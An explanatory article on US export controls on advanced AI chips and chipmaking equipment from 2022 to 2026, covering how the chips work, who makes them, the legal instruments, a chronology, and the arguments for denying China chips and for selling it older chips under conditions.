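# US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, 2022–2026

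## The chips, the machines and the law behind the controls

US export controls on advanced AI chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain processors, or the machines that make them, to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of the present rules on 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden, and tightened them several times before he left office. Donald Trump's second administration, which began in January 2025, dropped one of Biden's rules, allowed some sales that Biden's officials had refused, and in November 2026 extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

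The government justifies the policy mainly on military grounds. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China wants advanced chips to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies, and large AI models could help it design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous weapons and plan operations faster. Whether the controls prevent any of this is disputed. Some analysts would withhold both chips and tools from China, others would sell it older chips under conditions, and critics of the whole policy call it self-defeating or illegitimate.

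### What AI chips do

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training searches for good values for these parameters. To train a language model, a computer runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of each next word with the real one, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. When a finished model is run, which is called inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time.

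Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Few of these multiplications depend on one another's results, so a chip can do thousands at once. A laptop's central processor is poorly suited to this because it has perhaps a dozen cores, each good at working quickly through varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that perform the same operation side by side. Companies first developed GPUs to draw video game graphics. Today's AI chips are either descendants of those GPUs or processors designed only for neural networks.

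An AI chip's speed depends on how fast data reaches the processor as well as how fast the processor does arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it once to produce one word. If the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second, each word takes at least 0.04 seconds, so a single user gets at most 25 words a second however fast the arithmetic is. Operators recover much of this loss by serving many users with each read of the model. To deliver data faster, makers of AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor and has thousands of vertical connections running through it. US rules already covered processors, and since December 2024 they have covered HBM too.

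Developing AI does not strictly require the newest chips. A buyer who cannot get the best ones can do the same calculations on a larger number of weaker ones, but this takes more electricity, more space and more data traffic between chips. Training a large model already requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The controls can therefore make AI development in China slower and more expensive, though how much is harder to establish.

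### Who makes them

The company that sells an AI chip rarely manufactures it. Nvidia, the Californian firm that dominates the market, and its rival AMD design their processors but own no chip factories. Designers lay out the circuits with specialised software, much of it from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, and send the result to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules use the term "front-end fabricator". Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of Nvidia's and AMD's AI processors. China's largest foundry is SMIC, in Shanghai.

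A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and builds up circuits on it layer by layer. A finished wafer carries dozens of copies of a large AI processor, and each copy is called a die. Each generation of a foundry's technology is called a node and has a name such as "7-nanometre" or "3-nanometre". A smaller number still indicates that the transistors, the switches that do the computing, are packed more densely and can do more calculation for the same electricity, though the numbers no longer correspond to any length on the chip.

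The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the pattern of a layer onto the wafer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, so they can print in one exposure fine patterns that may take a DUV machine several. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the main suppliers of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects each layer.

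After the foundry makes the wafer, a packager cuts it into dies, mounts one or more of them on a base, adds external connections and seals the package. In an AI chip, the package also holds the HBM, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or from Micron in the United States. TSMC packages many AI chips itself. Specialised firms such as ASE in Taiwan also package chips for hire, and the American rules call them OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Regulators care about packaging because a designer can order a die that looks harmless and have another firm assemble it into a product above the legal limit.

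The United States is thus strong in design, software and several kinds of tool, while most advanced manufacturing happens in East Asia. In a proclamation on semiconductor imports in the Federal Register (2026), President Trump acknowledged that domestic capacity in chips, and in tools such as advanced lithography and etching machines, falls short of domestic demand. Controls applied only at American ports would miss most AI chips, which go from Taiwan to their buyers without passing through the United States. Much of the law's complexity comes from the effort to cover these chips.

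### How US law covers them

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and keep a list of foreign parties it considers a threat. The agency may also change the rules without asking for public comment first. Most of the chip rules have been interim final rules, which take effect immediately or almost immediately, while the agency still collects comments.

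The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They apply to goods inside the United States, to American-made goods anywhere, and to foreign goods that contain more than a small share of American parts. After BIS restricted one of its customers, Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea, and its compliance staff concluded that the machines had become foreign goods. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the statute allows, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

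Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the item and the destination. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a code. 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, defined by their performance, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send AI chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany required a licence.

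A licence permits an exporter to send specified goods to a specified buyer. The applicant describes the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS decides under a review policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts. The choice of policy can matter more than the licence requirement. In January 2026 the Trump administration moved some older AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the change applies only to exports from the United States, and that re-exports from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first to qualify for case-by-case review.

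The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell specified goods without a licence, and BIS presumes denial for most of them. Sellers also have to check whether a customer is an alias of a listed organisation. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million after supplying an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the list. Subsidiaries with their own names have been a larger gap, because a listing traditionally applied only to the party it named. In September 2025 BIS extended listings to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule", and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

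Before 2022 the government used these powers mostly against individual companies. In April 2018 BIS cut off the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American suppliers for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It restored ZTE's access that July, after the company agreed to pay a further $1 billion. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, ZTE's larger competitor, on the Entity List. TSMC was still making Huawei's chips, so in 2020 BIS extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

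In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule. It brings a foreign-made item under US control if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or if a major part of the plant that made it is. The rule also has a condition on the item's destination or recipient. For example, two German subsidiaries of the engineering group Bosch supplied sensors and automotive software to Huawei or its affiliates. Miller & Chevalier explain that these goods needed an American licence because the plants relied on chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology or software, and because Bosch knew who the end user was. BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026.

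The same logic applies to an AI processor that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese foundry makes. The chip may contain no American parts and never enter the United States, but the foundry uses American tools. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities that were developing such chips to the Entity List under "footnote 4", which applies a direct product rule to them. Foundries have since needed a licence to send those entities chips of their own design, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has argued that the method works because it is extremely difficult to make chips above its limits without American technology, software and tools, an argument that holds only as long as Chinese factories cannot replace them.

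Lawyers and former officials still disagree over how the rules fit together. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over the diversion of AI chips to China, but without the footnote 4 designation that extends controls to certain foreign-made chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in Biden's National Security Council, argued that the listing would do almost nothing because Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* cites a separate direct product rule that covers advanced AI chips worldwide, whoever the buyer is. That rule seems to answer McGuire's objection for top processors, but the objection still holds for weaker chips, which the rule doesn't cover.

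These instruments all cover things that someone ships or transmits. BIS had advised that renting out time on a chip in a data centre was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence for AI chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority under the 2018 act.

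### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

Most dates mark the day the government released or announced the measure. The measure usually appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, a few days later.

| Date | Administration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Biden | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 17 October 2023 | Biden | BIS tightens the limits on chips and extends them to more countries |
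| 2 December 2024 | Biden | BIS adds controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment |
| 13 January 2025 | Biden | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| 15 January 2025 | Biden | BIS requires foundries and packagers to check whose chips they make |
| 9 April 2025 | Trump | Government requires a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| 13 May 2025 | Trump | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
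| 14 July 2025 | Trump | Nvidia announces that the government will license H20 sales after all |
| 29 September 2025 | Trump | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 10 November 2025 | Trump | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump | Trump announces that he will allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip |
| 13 January 2026 | Trump | BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
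| 9 November 2026 | Trump | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 |
| 15 November 2026 | Trump | BIS releases its rule on rented computing power and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 23 November 2026 | Trump | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

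## The case for denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them

When BIS issued the first rules in October 2022, it gave military reasons for the controls and also a human rights reason, that the Chinese authorities use AI surveillance tools to monitor and track citizens. Supporters of denial accept these reasons and argue that China should get neither advanced chips nor the machines that make them, even if the buyer is a civilian company.

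Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the controls three weeks before the first rules appeared. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology summit, he said that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The limit on what China could buy had risen as American technology advanced, but the new aim gives Washington no reason to raise it. Sullivan also argued that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep technology from it, saying that the restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers.

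The most detailed version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. Anthropic extended the argument in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China. The company's reasoning is explicit enough to check, but its factual claims need support from elsewhere because it competes with Chinese developers and would gain if the controls held them back.

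Members of both parties in Congress also support this view. On 12 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence said that Congress "must immediately pass" four export-control bills as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). They were responding to press reports linking Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that day, to an executive of Megaspeed whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, as calling for "strong safeguards when it comes to our technology and export controls". Three House Democrats made a similar case that month in a letter to the commerce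 secretary, writing that these chips will shape "artificial intelligence, military modernisation and economic competition", according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats demand answers on Trump's AI policy*.

The argument rests on four premises, and the case for denial needs all of them.

### 1. AI capability depends on computing power

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model gets better across a wide range of tasks, fairly predictably, as its developer spends more computing power on training it. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

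Amodei argues that efficient engineering can't make up for a shortage of chips, as many people concluded it could from DeepSeek's success, because greater efficiency improves results at every level of spending. Suppose a new method doubles what each dollar of training buys. On his figures, a company with $10 million to spend rises from 40% to about 46%, and one with $100 million rises from 60% to about 66%, so the gap between them is still 20 points. In his account, companies don't respond to cheaper training by buying fewer chips. Better models are worth so much that companies spend the savings on training still better ones.

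This argument works only if both sides have the new method. A Chinese developer that found one and kept it secret could close some of the gap. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments, so the side with more chips should find more improvements. It expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research.

Supporters of denial don't expect the shortage to show immediately. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had. He thought DeepSeek's results were unsurprising with that many chips, and he predicted that the gap would grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington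 think tank, gives a similar account. It judged that China had enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 processors, and possibly runs several times larger. But if trends continue, training one leading model by 2030 will take millions of processors. The test of this premise is therefore whether Chinese models have fallen further behind as training runs have grown.

### 2. China cannot soon replace the foreign supply

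Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China would achieve little if Chinese factories could make comparable chips in comparable numbers. Amodei argued in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best and that China might not be able to make enough of them. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate, based on the two companies' product plans, that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

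Supporters of denial therefore insist on controlling tools as well as chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese chipmakers cannot produce enough good processors to threaten the American lead without EUV machines and with less access to DUV machines and the engineers who maintain them. It adds that China cannot make HBM at scale. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that chips and chipmaking tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

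Critics reply that denial gives China a reason to build the industry it lacks. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip subsidies, including the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund, years before the October 2022 controls. That shows that the Chinese government already wanted self-sufficiency, but not that Chinese companies would have bought domestic chips, and so funded their improvement, while they could still buy better American ones.

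ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes the dispute as one about how quickly transformative AI will arrive and what Chinese chip factories will be able to do by then. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027. If he is roughly right, a Chinese industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to matter. If such systems are 20 years away, denying China chips now may gain the US a few years' advantage when it matters little, and leave it with a stronger competitor later. The case for denial therefore also depends on how many AI chips China can make itself and whether anyone can keep it from getting the machines that make advanced ones.

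### 3. The United States and its allies can enforce the rules

Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to prevent China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that his concern was with millions. He argued that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade, but that it is hard to hide $100 billion or even $10 billion. He estimated that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, twice the smaller amount he thought hard to hide.

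He cited the mix of chips that DeepSeek reportedly held as evidence for this. Some were H100s, which the rules had always barred from China, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Others were H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, or H20s, which were still legal at the time and which he wanted BIS to ban. He reasoned that if the controls had been useless, DeepSeek would probably have owned only H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

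By May 2026 Anthropic was calling Chinese evasion of the controls "an open secret". It cited Chinese companies that trained models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, and American prosecutors' charges that servers worth $2.5 billion had been diverted. The value of that one case is between the amount Amodei thought a buyer could hide and the amount he thought would be hard to hide. Anthropic concluded that the government should close the gaps in the controls and spend more on enforcement.

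Controlling chipmaking tools also requires the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan. Sullivan had said that controls work as a strategic asset only if they are "robust, durable, and comprehensive". The senators behind the MATCH Act, one of the four bills the House chairs want, would have Washington first seek matching restrictions from allies, then impose its own on foreign suppliers if talks fail. The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, according to Arthur Zhang of The Epoch Times. The main test of enforceability is whether smuggling and rented computing undo the controls. The controls could also fail if Chinese designers can have chips made abroad.

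### 4. The years gained matter for military power or for safety

The military case for the controls is that they could keep China from getting powerful AI at the same time as the United States. Amodei argued that if China obtains millions of chips, both countries will have AI that greatly speeds up science and technology. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China cannot get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a time. That lead might become lasting, since AI systems can help build better ones.

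Anthropic argues that even a short lead has military value, because a government can put a new capability into the field within weeks. It cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. Anthropic also argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out the surveillance and enforcement that repression requires, and that powerful AI may remove that need.

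The safety case for export controls is that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies have reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments have reason to avoid regulating them. Amodei has relied on this argument more as he has grown more worried about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, he argued that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead, giving companies room to be more careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad.

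In the same essay he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. A 90-day wait would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 12 to 24 months, but most of a four-month lead, and the delay would recur with every generation of models. Chip controls might make such waits possible by preserving a longer lead.

This argument has two difficulties. The first is that American companies also race one another, and denying chips to China doesn't change that. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage that The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes. A lead over China gives these companies room to be cautious, but they will use it only if a law or an agreement makes them all slow down together, which is why Amodei also asks for legislation. The second is that President Trump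 draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China, citing the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation.

The other difficulty is how China would respond. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express columnist objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist relies on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops doing this when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and a smaller supply of chips does not have that effect in the model. Anthropic argues that dialogue with Chinese experts on safety is most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead. Statistics can show how many months the controls have gained and what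 they cost, but they cannot settle this disagreement, because the value of those months depends on judgements about Chinese intentions and about AI itself.

### How large a lead, and for what purpose

Supporters of denial disagree about how far ahead the United States should be. Sullivan wanted the largest lead possible, so he named no figure. Anthropic names a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models by 2028, though it hopes the lead will still be growing then. A government content with a fixed lead could sell China anything older than the margin it wants to keep, which is close to the position of those who favour selling older chips under conditions. But if it wants the largest lead possible, every sale that helps Chinese developers works against that goal.

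Supporters of the controls also differ over their purpose. BIS cites weapons, military planning and surveillance. In his 2025 essay, Amodei said he wanted to prevent military dominance and that China should share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. But a year later, Anthropic described a desirable future in which Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. The military aim alone does not easily justify that kind of commercial leadership. The House Democrats explicitly cited economic competition.

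Which leaks matter depends on the purpose of the controls. An army could run existing models on a modest number of chips, so a policy aimed only at military use would have to stop even small shipments to the armed forces and their suppliers. A policy aimed at the whole Chinese AI industry can succeed even if a few thousand chips get through, but it must keep civilian companies such as Alibaba from getting them in bulk. The broad US rules fit the second aim better, although BIS justifies them by the first. Supporters can reply that the two aims are difficult to separate because the Chinese military buys commercial models. Anthropic says the military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

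### What would count as failure

Amodei has come closest to naming a test of whether the controls work. By his 2025 account, they fail if China obtains the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful AI would require in 2026 or 2027. A good Chinese model trained on tens of thousands of chips doesn't count as a failure. Anthropic's version of the test concerns the models. In the bad outcome it describes for 2028, Chinese systems are only a few months behind American ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", which is closer to that outcome than to the one it wants.

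Anthropic nevertheless called the controls "incredibly successful". It attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, evasion of the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chhabra blamed the Biden administration for acting too slowly. Sullivan did not say in his speech what would show that the controls had failed, and neither did the House chairs in their November statement. The chairs treated the suspected diversion of chips as a reason for stricter laws.

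This reply is reasonable up to a point, because the results of a leaky rule don't show what a tight one would achieve. But it makes the view hard to refute, since supporters can treat almost any Chinese success as evidence of another gap to close. The case for denial therefore depends mostly on enforcement. The United States has been closing gaps since 2022, and if large new ones keep opening, supporters can no longer defend denial by citing what perfect enforcement would have done.

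## The case for selling China older chips under conditions

Supporters of conditional sales agree with the denial camp that China should not get the newest American AI chips, but they would sell it chips a generation or two behind, in limited numbers, to keep the Chinese market. They argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and that Huawei will use the money and experience to build chips that compete with American ones around the world.

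The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whose company has a great deal to gain. In May 2025 he predicted that the Chinese AI market would be worth about $50 billion within two or three years, and said that serving it would create American jobs, according to Fortune (2025). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him in December 2026 of putting national security at risk for profit. But the argument doesn't depend on Huang's motives, and several officials in Trump's second administration adopted it, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary; David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI; and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS.

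### Holding the market

Huang told House committees on 1 December 2026 that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market". In *‘I take full responsibility’*, he compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where he said the United States had let China take the lead. He argued that a country that builds its data centres on American equipment is more likely to use American AI models, and that this equipment gives Washington more say over who gets the best technology, influence that goes to China if the country builds on Huawei's equipment instead.

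In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure", citing a fall in the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Axios (2025). By that October he put the share at zero. The figures show that Nvidia lost the market, but not whether its loss left China's AI developers or the United States better or worse off.

Before Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, Sacks said that Beijing wanted Huawei to dominate the Chinese market and then the world market, and that Huawei would like nothing better than a ban on American chips. The Daily Wire quotes him as ruling out sales of "the latest and greatest" but favouring a "less current chip" that could take share from Huawei. He had defended sales of the weaker H20 on the same grounds in July 2025.

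The sales could also fund American research, since a chip designer pays for its next generation largely from sales of the current one. Each order that moves from Huawei to Nvidia would help Nvidia's research and hurt Huawei's. Nvidia gains less when chips are scarce, because it might otherwise have sold the same processor to another buyer at a similar price. Huawei loses the order either way, so the harm to Huawei is the stronger part of this argument.

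ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast discussion of the H20 decision, adds that China may have less reason to risk a conflict over Taiwan if Chinese companies depend on chips that TSMC makes there.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia's customers find it harder to switch suppliers than most hardware buyers do because of CUDA, the software platform Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its processors. CUDA includes a programming language, libraries of ready-made code and debugging tools, and Nvidia designed it only for its own chips.

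Most AI developers don't write CUDA code every day. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which is free and works with several makes of chip. When the model has to multiply two large tables of numbers, PyTorch passes the job to a library, which runs a small program called a kernel on the processor. The kernel divides the work among the chip's circuits and fetches each block of numbers from memory before a circuit needs it. A badly timed kernel makes a chip with a high rated speed perform poorly. Nvidia's engineers and customers have spent years tuning these kernels.

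Huawei has its own platform, CANN, and a version of PyTorch that runs on its Ascend chips. A developer with an ordinary model may have to change only a few lines of code to switch. Switching is harder for new kinds of model, for which developers write their own kernels, and for large training runs, which need code for passing data between chips. Developers have to rewrite and retest both the kernels and this code. CUDA therefore makes switching harder for companies that train leading models than for companies that only run finished ones.

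The platform also gets better as more people use it. Programmers publish kernels, report faults and learn skills that employers want, which draws in more programmers. Huang said in October 2025 that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). If they moved to Ascend, their work would improve Huawei's software instead. Chinese developers also release many models for anyone to download, and if they tuned those models for Ascend first, foreign users would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips.

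Lutnick made the same connection in July 2025, when the government agreed to license the H20. He told CNBC that "developers are the key to technology" (Briefly, *Howard Lutnick says he's fine with Nvidia selling its 'fourth best'*). According to Rabello (2025, *Lutnick*), he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the set of layers an AI service needs, from chips through software to models.

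The argument's supporters rarely mention that Chinese companies also use CUDA when they rent Nvidia chips in South-East Asia or buy smuggled ones. Leaky controls may therefore have slowed the move to Huawei's software, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing could speed it up.

### Can China be made dependent?

Amodei replied to Lutnick's argument in January 2026, writing, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it, but that this will take many years, and that American chips would give it "a big boost" in the meantime.

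This is a strong reply because Washington can only cap the number of chips sold, and Beijing decides how many enter the country. Beijing can admit enough for the developers who most need them and tell everyone else to buy from Huawei, so that Huawei keeps its customers while the best Chinese laboratories get better hardware.

Supporters of sales can answer that Chinese companies may still want American chips even if Beijing wants its own industry. Nvidia's former 95% share suggests that most of them preferred its chips. To build up Huawei, Beijing has to push them towards worse products, and that slows China's own AI developers. The United States loses little by offering chips that Beijing refuses, and Huawei loses orders if Beijing accepts them. The dependence doesn't have to be permanent. According to Quartz, Lutnick said that the Chinese are "more than capable of building their own" chips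 and that the aim was to stay one step ahead so that they keep buying.

The answer works well if Beijing either refuses all the chips or lets companies choose freely, but less well if it admits only the chips that help it most. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales that Washington had licensed.

A second weakness is that trying to use China's dependence on American chips could drive buyers away. ChinaTalk discusses whether Washington could exploit that dependence later. The obvious way is to threaten to cut off supplies, but the threat gives customers a reason to find another supplier before Washington carries it out. Chinese buyers had already seen the US government block H20 sales in April 2025 and reverse the decision three months later.

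Even if American companies kept a large share of the chip market, they might not keep one in AI models and cloud services. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that a country's gains in one of these markets can reduce its share of another. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's processors can use them to build models and cloud services that compete with American ones. The article favours renting foreign customers computing power in American data centres, which would earn revenue while keeping the chips in the United States.

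### The premises

The case for conditional sales needs four things to be true.

1. China would buy the chips. Chinese companies may want them, but their government can stop them. Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips" in favour of domestic ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Lutnick may have made this worse, since some senior Chinese leaders found his remark about addiction insulting, as OODA Loop notes. Huang himself said in May 2026 that China has all the chips it needs and so doesn't need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If he is right, denial has failed, but so has the main reason to expect Chinese customers. The test is whether selling China older chips has kept it dependent on them.

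2. Buying them would slow Huawei. Brookings argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in making its own. That implies that easier access would reduce the investment. But Huawei loses a sale only if it had a chip to sell. If it already sells everything its factories can produce, a company that buys H200s is adding to its Ascends rather than replacing them. American sales might still weaken Huawei later, once it can make more than its customers want. The test is therefore how many AI chips China can make for itself, and whether factories or customers set the limit.

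3. Chips a generation or two old do not close the gap. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the H200 about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. It cited estimates that American companies would produce at least 50 times as many chips as Chinese ones in 2026, after adjusting for performance. On those figures, selling China 2% of American output would double its new supply, although American companies would still have about 25 times as much to sell to everyone else. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The test is what the shortage of chips has done to Chinese AI, because older chips matter most if that shortage is what holds its developers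 back.

4. The government can set conditions on the sales and check them. The January 2026 rule limits shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers, and requires laboratories in the United States to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Exporters must also identify certain remote users of their customers' chips, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains. A licensed buyer has something to lose by breaking the terms, which a smuggler does not. The test is whether smuggling and rented computing undo the controls.

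Two defenders of the sales have raised doubts about the fourth premise. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 enforcement positions instead of 299, and 65 officials overseas instead of 25. Huang conceded in his Senate testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, said Huang had also acknowledged in a closed session that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, which he had previously denied (WXXI News 2026, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*).

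### How much to sell, and why

The second and third premises are hard to reconcile. A few thousand chips would do little for Chinese AI, but they would also take few sales from Huawei and leave most developers looking for another supplier. Large sales could keep the market for US suppliers, but they would greatly increase China's computing power.

Kessler has defended the policy with two arguments that conflict, because a small number of shipments cannot strengthen the American position in China by much. In January 2026 he said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, reports that he confirmed at a July hearing that Chinese companies had bought an undisclosed number of the chips. He then played down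 the danger, it says, by saying that there had been "very few shipments".

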